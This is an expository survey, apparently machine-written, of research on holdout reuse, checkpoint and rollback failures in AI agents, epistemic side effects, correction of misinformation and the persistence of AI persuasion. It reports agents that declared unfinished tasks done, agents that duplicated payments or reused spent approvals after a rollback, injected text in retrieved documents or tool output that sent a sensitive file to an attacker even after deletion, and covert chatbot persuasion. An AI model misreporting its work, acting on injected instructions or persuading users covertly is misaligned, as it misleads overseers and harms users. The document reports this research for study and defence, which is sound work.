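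Suppose a battery's usage log suggests a capacity of 47 ampere-hours, with a standard error of 1, and a quick measurement gives 44, with a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared standard error. The log therefore gets four times the weight of the measurement, and the estimate is (4 × 47 + 44)/5 = 46.4, with a standard error of about 0.9. A Kalman filter, the standard method for linear systems, repeats this calculation as new data arrive. Its result depends on the wear model, so if the model has capacity fading at a steady rate, the estimate will be slow to reflect the kind of acceleration that Wheeler and colleagues found.

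A capacity test measures battery health more directly. The tester charges the battery fully, drains it at a known current until the voltage reaches a set limit, and multiplies the current by the time taken. At the 2 amperes used for the NASA cells, draining 1.86 ampere-hours takes about 56 minutes. The test takes the battery out of service and adds a cycle of wear. Park and colleagues' method avoids both problems by using data from ordinary charging, and *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* (2025) also aims to assess batteries in use.

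A load test on a mechanical part applies a force and measures how far the part deflects. Lupu and colleagues rested one of the robot's legs on a kitchen scale, pushed the leg down in steps of 0.1 radians and read off the force. They wanted the joint's stiffness for their simulation, but repeating the test a few months later could show whether the joint had loosened. The test would be less useful for the bracket with damage of 0.7, because fatigue often has little effect on stiffness until a crack has grown. Loading the bracket until it breaks would use up the remaining life that the test was meant to measure.

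### A test set that wears out without changing

Machine learning researchers usually set aside some data, called a *holdout* or test set, to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. They can reuse it safely if they chose all the models in advance. But if they use one result to decide what to try next, they may pick up on chance patterns in that data set, and its estimates can become less reliable with reuse even though the file has not changed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem.

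Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to demonstrate that reusing a holdout set can inflate a model's score on it. They generated a training set and a holdout set, each with 10,000 examples and 10,000 variables, and assigned every example one of two labels at random, so no model could predict the labels of new examples with more than 50% accuracy. An imaginary analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, strongly enough to pass a threshold. The analyst's model then predicted each label by a vote of the best 500 variables. It scored over 63% on the holdout.

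Luck alone explains the score. About 500 of the 10,000 variables should pass both checks by chance. A typical one predicts the holdout labels correctly about 50.6% of the time, and 500 of them voting together reach about 63%. On fresh data, their accuracy would fall back to 50%.

A checksum of the holdout file would show no change, but the analyst's model now depends on chance patterns in the file. Another analyst who had seen none of the results could still use the file as if it were new, so how worn the data are depends on who is using them.

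Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the holdout only through the program, for example to ask how accurate a model is. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on both sets and compares the two, using a threshold with some random noise added.
2. If the answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, which reveals very little about the holdout.
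3. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and takes one unit off a fixed budget, B.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout and gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy, to within about 0.04. The settings were looser than those the proof requires. The theorem says that with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided the number of holdout examples n is at least of the order of

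(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))},

where m is the number of queries. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n. The budget is more expensive. Where the square-root term applies, a budget 100 times as large needs about 10 times as many examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit on bad hypotheses as a weakness, and proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers and works for a wider range of hypotheses.

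The budget tracks wear on the holdout only if every query goes through the program. An analyst who opens the file directly can learn chance patterns in the data without using any of the budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data, because restoring the file from a backup brings back the same examples.

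## Rolling back a software agent while the outside world stays changed

A program can copy most of a software agent's state and later restore it exactly. The copy may include the agent's conversation, its files and the memory of running programs. But if the agent sent an email or made a payment after the copy was made, restoring the copy won't unsend the email or return the money. The agent then continues from a state that predates these actions, while their effects remain.

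### What a checkpoint saves

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of selected parts of a system, and a *rollback* loads that copy. Suppose a coding agent edits a web page, starts a test server that loads the new page, and emails a colleague to say that the page is ready. An error then stops the agent, and the user rolls back to a checkpoint from before the edit. The rollback restores only the parts of the system inside the recovery boundary.

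Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems for AI agents and found three common boundaries on what they save. Framework checkpoints save the conversation, task progress and intermediate results, as in the agent-building toolkits LangGraph and CrewAI. Workspace checkpoints mainly save the project's files, as in the agents Hermes and Cline. Virtual-machine checkpoints save the files and memory of an isolated computer, including its running programs, as in E2B, a cloud service that rents out such computers.

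| Boundary | Agent's conversation | Edited page | Test server | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Restored | Stays edited | Keeps running | Stays sent |
| Workspace | Varies by system | Restored | Keeps running | Stays sent |
| Virtual machine | Restored if the agent runs inside the machine | Restored | Not running | Stays sent |

After a framework rollback, the agent finds an edited page that it has no record of editing. A workspace rollback restores the old page in the file, but the server may still be serving the new one from memory.

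Individual systems also have their own gaps. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB. When it restores files from an earlier checkpoint, it removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so a user who goes back five turns gets files from five turns ago but a conversation that is one turn shorter. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

Frameworks also differ in which steps they repeat after a restore. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but in the tests it reran completed steps, including steps with outside effects. LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash, but not after pausing for a person's answer.

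### Old state in a present world

Wu and colleagues describe an agent system as a set of parts that change separately, such as the conversation, the files and each running program. A checkpoint covers some set K of these parts. After a rollback, the system is in the *recovered configuration*

X = (sᵢ for each part i in K; ρⱼ for each part j outside K; W),

where sᵢ is the saved state of a covered part, ρⱼ is whatever state an uncovered part ends up in, and W is the outside world as it is now. An uncovered part may keep its present state, restart from an older one, or get its state from somewhere else.

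If the web-page agent checkpoints its workspace at 10:00 and the user rolls back at 10:20, the files return to their 10:00 state, but the server and the colleague's inbox stay as they were at 10:20. Every file can match its saved copy exactly, even though this combination of files, server and inbox has never existed before.

A safe rollback therefore needs more than an accurate copy. Wu and colleagues call the further requirement *execution continuity*. The decisions, approvals and assumptions that an agent carries across a rollback must fit together as they could in some valid run without one. A rollback can break continuity by producing a combination of states that no such run could reach, or by allowing a next step that no such run would allow. They identify five ways this happens:

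- *Incomplete coverage* means that the checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on. An agent checks a deployment file and saves the note "validated", but the file itself is outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent deploys it unchecked.
- An *inconsistent checkpoint* contains parts from different moments. An agent patches a security hole, runs the tests and notes that they passed. The rollback brings back the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the patch, so the agent submits the unpatched file.
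- An *external mismatch* arises when the saved state depends on outside facts that have since changed. An agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and after a rollback the agent uses the old list.
- *Unbound replay* means that a repeated step can turn out differently, with nothing tying it to the original result. An agent tests a program with a random sample of checks, and one check finds a defect. The agent crashes before saving the result, draws a different sample after the restore, and releases the program.
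- An *unrecorded effect* is an outside change that the agent no longer has any record of. An agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before saving the key's name. After the restore, it asks for another. The first key still works, but nobody is keeping track of it.

None of these failures requires a damaged checkpoint or a fault in the rollback program.

### Two payments under one approval

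Wu and colleagues reproduced one unrecorded effect from start to finish in LangGraph. Their agent checks an invoice, asks the user to approve it, pays it and fetches a receipt. Paying and fetching the receipt are in the same workflow step, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when a step is complete. The agent pays, but the receipt service then returns an error, so the step never completes.

| Moment | Latest checkpoint | Payments made |
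|---|---|---|
| User approves the invoice | Approved, not paid | 0 |
| Payment goes through | Approved, not paid | 1 |
| Receipt request fails and the step stops | Approved, not paid | 1 |
| LangGraph restores the checkpoint | Approved, not paid | 1 |
| The step runs again | Approved, not paid | 2 |
| Receipt arrives and the step completes | Approved, paid | 2 |

The final checkpoint could have come from an uninterrupted run, with one approval and one receipt. The second payment appears only in the payment service's records. In the demonstration, the receipt service's failure was deliberate, but an ordinary outage at the same moment would have the same effect.

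Saving "paid" before sending the money doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that crashes between the two steps will skip a payment it never made. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and triggered a failure between the action and the checkpoint each time. Acting first led to a wrong result in 90 workflows, and saving first did so in 93. These rates are high because the failures were deliberately timed to cause errors, so they don't show how often such errors happen in normal use.

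A better remedy requires support from the payment service. The agent's program can create a reference number for the payment in an earlier step, so that the checkpoint includes it. If the payment step runs again, it sends the same number, and a service that records the numbers it has handled can return the first result without paying twice. The program can also ask the service, before any retry, whether the payment has already gone through.

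Even without a crash, one approval can lead to several actions. Khan resumed several processes at once from the same pending approval. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so ten processes would make ten payments. When the processes resumed one after another, the approval worked only once. Before any step runs, Khan's fix marks the approval as used in a record that all the processes share, so only one of them can continue.

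Khan also found that if someone returns to the approval checkpoint in LangGraph and gives a different answer, the framework stores the new answer but never uses it. This happened in all five releases tested.

### How often rollbacks go wrong

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for 1,735 executions, to see how common the five failures are. Most of the tasks were command-line work, and the rest involved operating systems, databases and a simulated household. After each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. The table gives the percentage of executions with each failure, and one execution can have several.

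| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B avoids the two internal failures because it saves files and memory together. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them alongside a conversation from a different point in time, so inconsistent checkpoints are common. Saving more of the agent's state doesn't protect against changes in the outside world, though, and half of E2B's executions still went differently when repeated.

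CrewAI's zero for external mismatch is less impressive than it looks because its checkpoints came from the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date. Unrecorded effects are rare mainly because few tasks used outside services, so an agent that handles bookings or payments all day would probably have many more.

The study also defines security failures broadly, counting any difference that could change the task's outcome. Still, when Wu and colleagues picked 30 of the confirmed failures and built an attack on each, all 30 worked. These attacks assume that the agent has loaded instructions written by the attacker.

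Some external mismatches come from phrases in saved state whose meaning depends on the circumstances. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 such phrases across all the executions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A saved instruction to use the prices "as of now" will refer to different prices after a rollback. An agent can avoid this by saving the specific date or version instead.

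### When a language model rewrites its request

A reference number prevents a double payment only if the retry uses the same number. An ordinary program replayed with its recorded inputs sends an identical request each time, but a language model writes a new one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and makes up a random reference for the transfer. After a crash and a restore, it makes up a different one. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing references, so it finds none and transfers $500 again. Turning off the model's random sampling isn't a reliable fix, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

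The experiment used the coding tool Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked references. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, while none of the 10 trials without a checkpoint did. The experiment was small and tested only one model, but the explanation should apply to any agent that lets the model write the reference.

Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use code. The agent uses the code, and someone then rolls the agent back to just before that. The agent has the code again and no memory of having used it. In the experiments, a server that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it a second time in both attempts. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every reuse, because the rollback did not change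 the list.

Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 agent frameworks and tools, including emails that CrewAI sent twice. They propose a program called ACRFence that would stand between the agent and its tools and keep its own log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log:

- If the request means the same as one in the log, the agent gets the recorded answer and nothing happens again.
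- If it differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If it would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent first.

The researchers tested the failures but did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would judge wrongly. For example, if the agent owes the same person $500 for each of two invoices, the second payment could look like a repeat of the first, and ACRFence would return the old receipt without paying.

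### When others have already used the result

Rolling back one part of a task can also invalidate later work that depends on it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and its second picks a time and sends invitations. The assistant then discovers that the first subtask used outdated calendars. The program can restore its state from the start of that subtask and run it again, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations already sent.

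DART is a recovery program that decides whether such a local rollback is valid. For a point in a subtask to count as a safe place to return to, it must meet four conditions:

1. The program can tell exactly which run of which subtask failed.
2. The subtask had reached a complete result at that point, so that nothing was half finished.
3. Starting again from there repeats only work within that subtask.
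4. The rules for the subtask's outside effects allow a return to that point.

DART can also return to the beginning of the subtask. Before restoring any checkpoint, it checks whether the rollback would undo output that a later, completed subtask has already used, or go back past an effect that the rules protect. It restores the latest checkpoint for which neither is true. If there is none, it reruns the whole task instead of rolling back locally.

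Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. When recovery had to preserve completed work, returning to the start of the failed subtask never worked, while DART succeeded every time. DART typically repeated one or two actions, while a complete rerun repeated 16 to 29. A LangGraph-based program that restored its own checkpoints also failed on scheduling tasks of this kind, although it succeeded on the navigation tasks. In an audit of 47 recovery events, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct.

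These results depend on people correctly describing each subtask's outputs and effects beforehand, and on failures producing a visible error. A stale calendar that causes no error would go unnoticed. The fallback, a complete rerun, is also less safe than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it "always safe but wasteful", because running the scheduling task again doesn't withdraw the first invitations. Unless the rerun cancels them, participants may end up with two meetings.

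Rules about effects require someone to classify the agent's actions. *Revisable by Design* uses four classes:

| Class | Examples | What undoing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | The opposite action |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A correction, or a cancellation with a fee |
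| Irreversible | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No acceptable remedy exists |

Actions in the paper's safest class, "idempotent," leave the outside world unchanged. An agent can undo setting a flag only if it knows the flag's old value.

The paper uses these classes to handle users who change their minds while an agent is working. The agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and goes back to just before it. It then reverses or compensates for what came later and continues. In 1,008 simulated runs, this produced results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the rule undoes everything after the conflict. If a traveller changes the flight, an agent that booked the hotel afterwards will cancel that booking too, even if the dates are the same, and may pay a fee.

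### What a failed attempt leaves behind

After a framework rollback, an agent may be working among files from an attempt it doesn't remember. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation, in which the leftovers come from another agent. They collected 198 code repositories and machines on which an earlier agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. A new agent then received the original request and these leftovers, but wasn't told about the earlier attempt. For comparison, the same agent also did the tasks from a clean start.

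| Agent | Repositories, clean start | Repositories, leftovers | Machines, clean start | Machines, leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every agent did worse on repositories with leftovers than on clean ones, even though most of the work seemed to be done. The median repository with leftovers already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash did best on clean repositories but came third and fourth on those with leftovers.

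The agents could have fixed most of the remaining faults. They passed 73 to 88% of the tests that the leftovers failed when they started clean, but only 14 to 48% when they started from the leftovers. In 59 to 88% of the unsuccessful runs on repositories, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. Li and colleagues attribute this to *acceptance bias*, in which an agent lets the existing work define what remains to be done instead of going back to the request. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had solved the same task from a clean start, looked through the earlier changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without changing a file.

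No agent in the repository tests discarded the earlier changes and started again, although this was always possible. A warning that the earlier attempt had failed might have helped, but the tests deliberately included none. They therefore show how leaving old files in place harms an agent's performance when it isn't told what happened, but not how well it would do if it were told.

Data left over from earlier tasks is a routine problem for agents that learn to use mobile phones. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on Android phones in the cloud. Fully restoring a phone takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every task, so the system only returns to the home screen. Files and clipboard contents can remain from one task to the next. The agent sees the phone through screenshots, so two phones in different states can look the same to it when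 both show the home screen.

Resetting the phone cannot undo some changes, such as a post on social media. Beechey and colleagues regard such lasting changes as useful practice for the real world, but they also found that a change left by one task can leave a later task with nothing to do, as when both ask for an alarm at seven o'clock. They therefore reset the phones completely from time to time. Their system also lets a task include a final clean-up phase, in which the agent must, for example, delete a file it created before it can move on.

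### Systems that restore more

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that research on agents with lasting state has paid more attention to storing and retrieving that state than to recovering it. Two recent systems show that recovery can work much better within a clear boundary.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and working directory together before each decision. An agent that is stuck can return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice and try something else, keeping a short summary of what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, this raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test, the agent continued from 50 runs that had already failed. It recovered in 30% of them when it could rewind and in 8% when it could not.

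They then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Does not restore the conversation | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Carries no summary back | 51.2% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent forgot changes that were still in the files. Restoring both without the summary was also worse, so returning exactly to the earlier state did not give the best result here. An agent that remembers nothing of a failed attempt can easily repeat it.

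One task shows why restoring a copy is better than repairing the damage. The agent had to fix a program for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. A wrong setting caused it to overwrite those files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent made new broken files that the program correctly rejected, but it failed the task because their contents differed from the originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to before the mistake, recovered the original files and kept its earlier repairs to the program.

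The tasks suit this method because many include operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only the working directory, so it can't undo a network request. It does avoid repeating requests made before the checkpoint, because it reads their results from a log.

Saving the memory of running programs as well as files is usually slow. In tests reported in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a checkpoint on E2B took about 1,070 milliseconds and a rollback about 425. These delays add up when an agent explores many solutions and repeatedly returns to earlier points. But a single step changed only about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory, so the DeltaBox system saves only the changes. It puts file changes in a separate layer and keeps a paused copy of the running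 program. To roll back, it switches to the old layers and starts a new program from the paused copy.

A rollback in DeltaBox takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, but the agent is waiting for the language model during that time anyway. The restored program receives no commands until both its files and its memory are in place, so it can't act on a mixture of old and new state. Fast rollbacks are also useful for tests, which often leave temporary files behind. DeltaBox can save a checkpoint before a test, record the result and then undo everything else the test changed.

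DeltaBox is this fast partly because it saves less. It does not save the operating system's core or any files outside the task's repository, and several attempts running side by side on one machine share them. Changes on other computers also remain after a rollback. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a write to a remote database requires support from outside the machine, such as a transaction that the database can cancel or a second action that compensates for the write.

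## What people and AI agents still believe after a reversal

If an agent emails a colleague that a web page is ready and its work is then rolled back, the colleague will still think the page is ready. No rollback can change what people believe, so the closest an agent can come to undoing a message is to send a correction. AI agents also keep information in their notes, conversations and stored computations, and a rollback can miss some of it.

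### Side effects on knowledge and belief

An *epistemic side effect* is an unintended change that an agent's actions make to what people or other agents know or believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, describe three types:

- *False beliefs.* An agent can create these by saying something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misread, or by changing the world without telling anyone. If someone secretly eats the cake in your fridge, you will still expect to have it after dinner.
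- *Ignorance.* If someone changes your password, you no longer know how to get into your account.
- *Harmful true beliefs.* Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed. It is open, but there is a pandemic and going there is dangerous. If a virtual assistant truthfully tells Bob that the mall is open, Bob may go and get infected.

Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true. If someone eats the cake in your fridge without you noticing, you still believe the cake is there, but you no longer know it. If they buy an identical cake before you look, your belief becomes true again and you regain your knowledge. But undoing a change can mislead someone who saw the change and not the reversal. If you saw the empty plate before the cake was replaced, you believe there is no cake, and the replacement makes that belief false.

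These effects are hard to check for. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) points out that we can see and respond to physical damage, but we can't inspect what is in someone's head.

### A reward that depends on what someone has seen

Klassen and colleagues adapt a method for avoiding physical side effects. A robot acts first and a human acts afterwards in the same place. The robot sees the full state, but the human sees only part of it. At every step except the last, the robot's reward is α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), its ordinary task reward times a weight. At the last step it is

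α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)].

V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from state s after observing the history h. The robot doesn't know what the human wants or how they will act, so E averages over the possibilities the robot considers. α₂ sets how much the human's prospects matter, and γ is the discount factor.

An ordinary value function V(s) would not work here, because the human chooses actions based on what they have seen rather than on the state. For example, a robot might open a cupboard containing expired food and close it again before anyone comes in. On another day, someone might glance inside before the robot closes it. The kitchen ends up in the same state both times, but in the second case the person knows about the food and may come back to eat it. V(s) must be the same in both cases, whereas V(h, s) can be lower in the second.

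As written, the reward also increases when the robot makes the human better off than before, which may encourage it to interfere. Klassen and colleagues suggest capping the human's term at its value in the starting state, so that the robot can lose reward by doing harm but can't gain extra by helping.

### The kitchen experiments

They tested the method in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then the human comes in. The human can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 4.01, the robot will take up to four actions to save the human one action.

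In experiments A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right one. The robot needs both and may leave them in either cupboard. The human wants either the utensils or the dishes, and looks first where they used to be.

- In A, the human wants the dishes.
- In B, the human wants the utensils.
- In C, the human wants the dishes and gives up after checking one cupboard.
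- In D, the floor is wet, which the human can tell only from a warning sign. The robot's shortest route knocks the sign over.
- In E, there is expired food in the right cupboard. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food, eats it and gets sick.

The table shows how many points the human lost because of what the robot did.

| What the robot's reward includes | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
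| Its own task only | 7 | 0 | Cannot finish | 10 | 8 |
| The human's prospects, as if the human saw everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| The human's prospects, given what the human has seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that considers only its own task puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the human sees everything uses the right cupboard, which would save steps for someone who knew where to look. Its zero in C is partly luck, because if the person in C had wanted the utensils, they would have checked the corner cupboard, found nothing and given up.

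The robot that takes account of what the human has seen gives up four extra points to put each item back in its own cupboard. It hasn't been asked to restore the kitchen, but does so because the human still believes the items are in their old places. It also walks around the sign in D and closes the cupboard in E. An earlier workshop version by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, explains that assuming full observability fails in D because the imagined human can see the wet floor, so the sign seems unnecessary.

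Klassen and colleagues designed these scenarios to illustrate the method. They wrote the possible human policies by hand and gave the robot the resulting values, which a real robot would have to estimate. In the workshop version, they suggest sampling things the human might want and using reinforcement learning to find a policy for each, provided the robot knows what the human can observe. But a simulated human who has learned to search well would check both cupboards, so the robot would probably underestimate the harm to someone who gives up after checking one.

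The reward also has no direct penalty for causing false beliefs. If a false belief never reduces the human's reward, the robot has no incentive to avoid causing it, even if the person would object to being misled. Rewarding the robot for keeping beliefs unchanged wouldn't solve this, because secretly eating the cake leaves your belief unchanged but makes it false.

### What a correction leaves behind

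When an agent tells people something false and then retracts it, the record is corrected, but the false claim may still affect how they think. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

In the usual experiment, participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. The participants then answer questions about what happened. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the withdrawn claim can still influence their reasoning even when they remember the correction or were warned about the effect beforehand.

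*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes two comparison groups, one that reads the claim without a correction and one that never reads the claim. People who read a correction usually rely on the claim less than the first group, but often more than the second. If the aim is to undo the claim's effect, the second group is the right comparison.

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction differ widely. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). That correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants,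 found that misinformation persisted after correction with an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, around ten times as large.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, warns against taking average effects from meta-analyses at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct science misinformation had on average failed, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations and a confidence interval that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

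Some experiments find little or no continued influence. In *Did he or didn't he?*, retracted accusations had a small lasting effect on impressions of a person in one of three experiments and none in the other two. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* found that corrected claims about a hospital had no effect on average, but negative and positive claims had opposite effects. Corrected negative claims still had an effect of 0.47 on people's general impression, while corrected positive claims had an effect of −0.53, meaning that opinion moved against the claim, so both kinds seem to have left people thinking worse of the hospital.

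Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the misinformation, and less successful after a delay or when people had encountered the claim several times. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, recommends explaining in detail why the claim is wrong. *Debriefing works* adds that telling people only that some of the information was false is usually not enough. An agent that notices its own mistake is well placed to follow this advice, since it is the source and can send a specific correction within seconds.

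Even a successful correction may not return people to their earlier beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A second conversation immediately afterwards rebutted each false claim, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This was an improvement, since most of the theories were false. The misleading conversation had also raised trust in generative AI by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured this before the correction, so the figure doesn't show whether the increase lasted.

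### How long AI persuasion lasts

A changed opinion can drift back on its own. Several studies have measured how much of an AI conversation's effect remains after a delay. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people to test whether reflective conversations could make them more aware that they might be wrong. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political conversations in the UK. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which had the longest follow-up of these studies.

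| Study | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
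| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The studies differ in topic and method, so the table doesn't show a single rate of decay. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was still present after two weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. They also tested whether an AI could persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and it raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation. About four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the money people gave while the effect lasted.

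These effects mostly come from conversations designed to persuade. Velez and colleagues' main experiment, with 3,160 people, was closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, a chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against a user's view of universal basic income. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot never mentioned the subject to four in ten of the users assigned to it.

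### Deleted text in a language model's cache

Language models can make the opposite mistake when someone withdraws a claim. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models often abandon a correct answer when they lose one piece of support for it, even though other evidence remains. For example, if two documents give Friday as a deadline and the user retracts one of them, the answer should still be Friday.

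If a retraction appears in the conversation, the model can read it. A program can also delete a claim from the conversation, as when it rolls back a rejected step, but the claim may remain in the model's *key/value cache*. For each token it processes, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Storing them saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. But if the program shortens the transcript and keeps the old cache, the model continues from computations based on the deleted text.

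Zhang and Yang designed an audit to separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text:

1. A model receives a task that involves sending a sensitive file. The finance desk is the only authorised recipient.
2. A tentative step adds text that names an attacker's address as the recipient. The text arrives in a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user's message.
3. The program rejects this step and deletes it from the transcript.
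4. The model receives a final request to deliver the file. In one version it continues from the old cache, and in the other from a cache rebuilt from the corrected transcript.

The final request contains the same tokens in both versions and never includes the attacker's address, so any difference in the result must come from the cache. Zhang and Yang tested 63 combinations of seven model families, three ways of delivering the text and three strengths of wording. The model sent the file to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

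In another version, the rejected text stayed in the transcript. The outcome matched the old-cache version in all 63 cases, so deleting the text while keeping the cache didn't change where the file went. Even text that stated a recipient without giving an instruction changed the result in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for a direct command.

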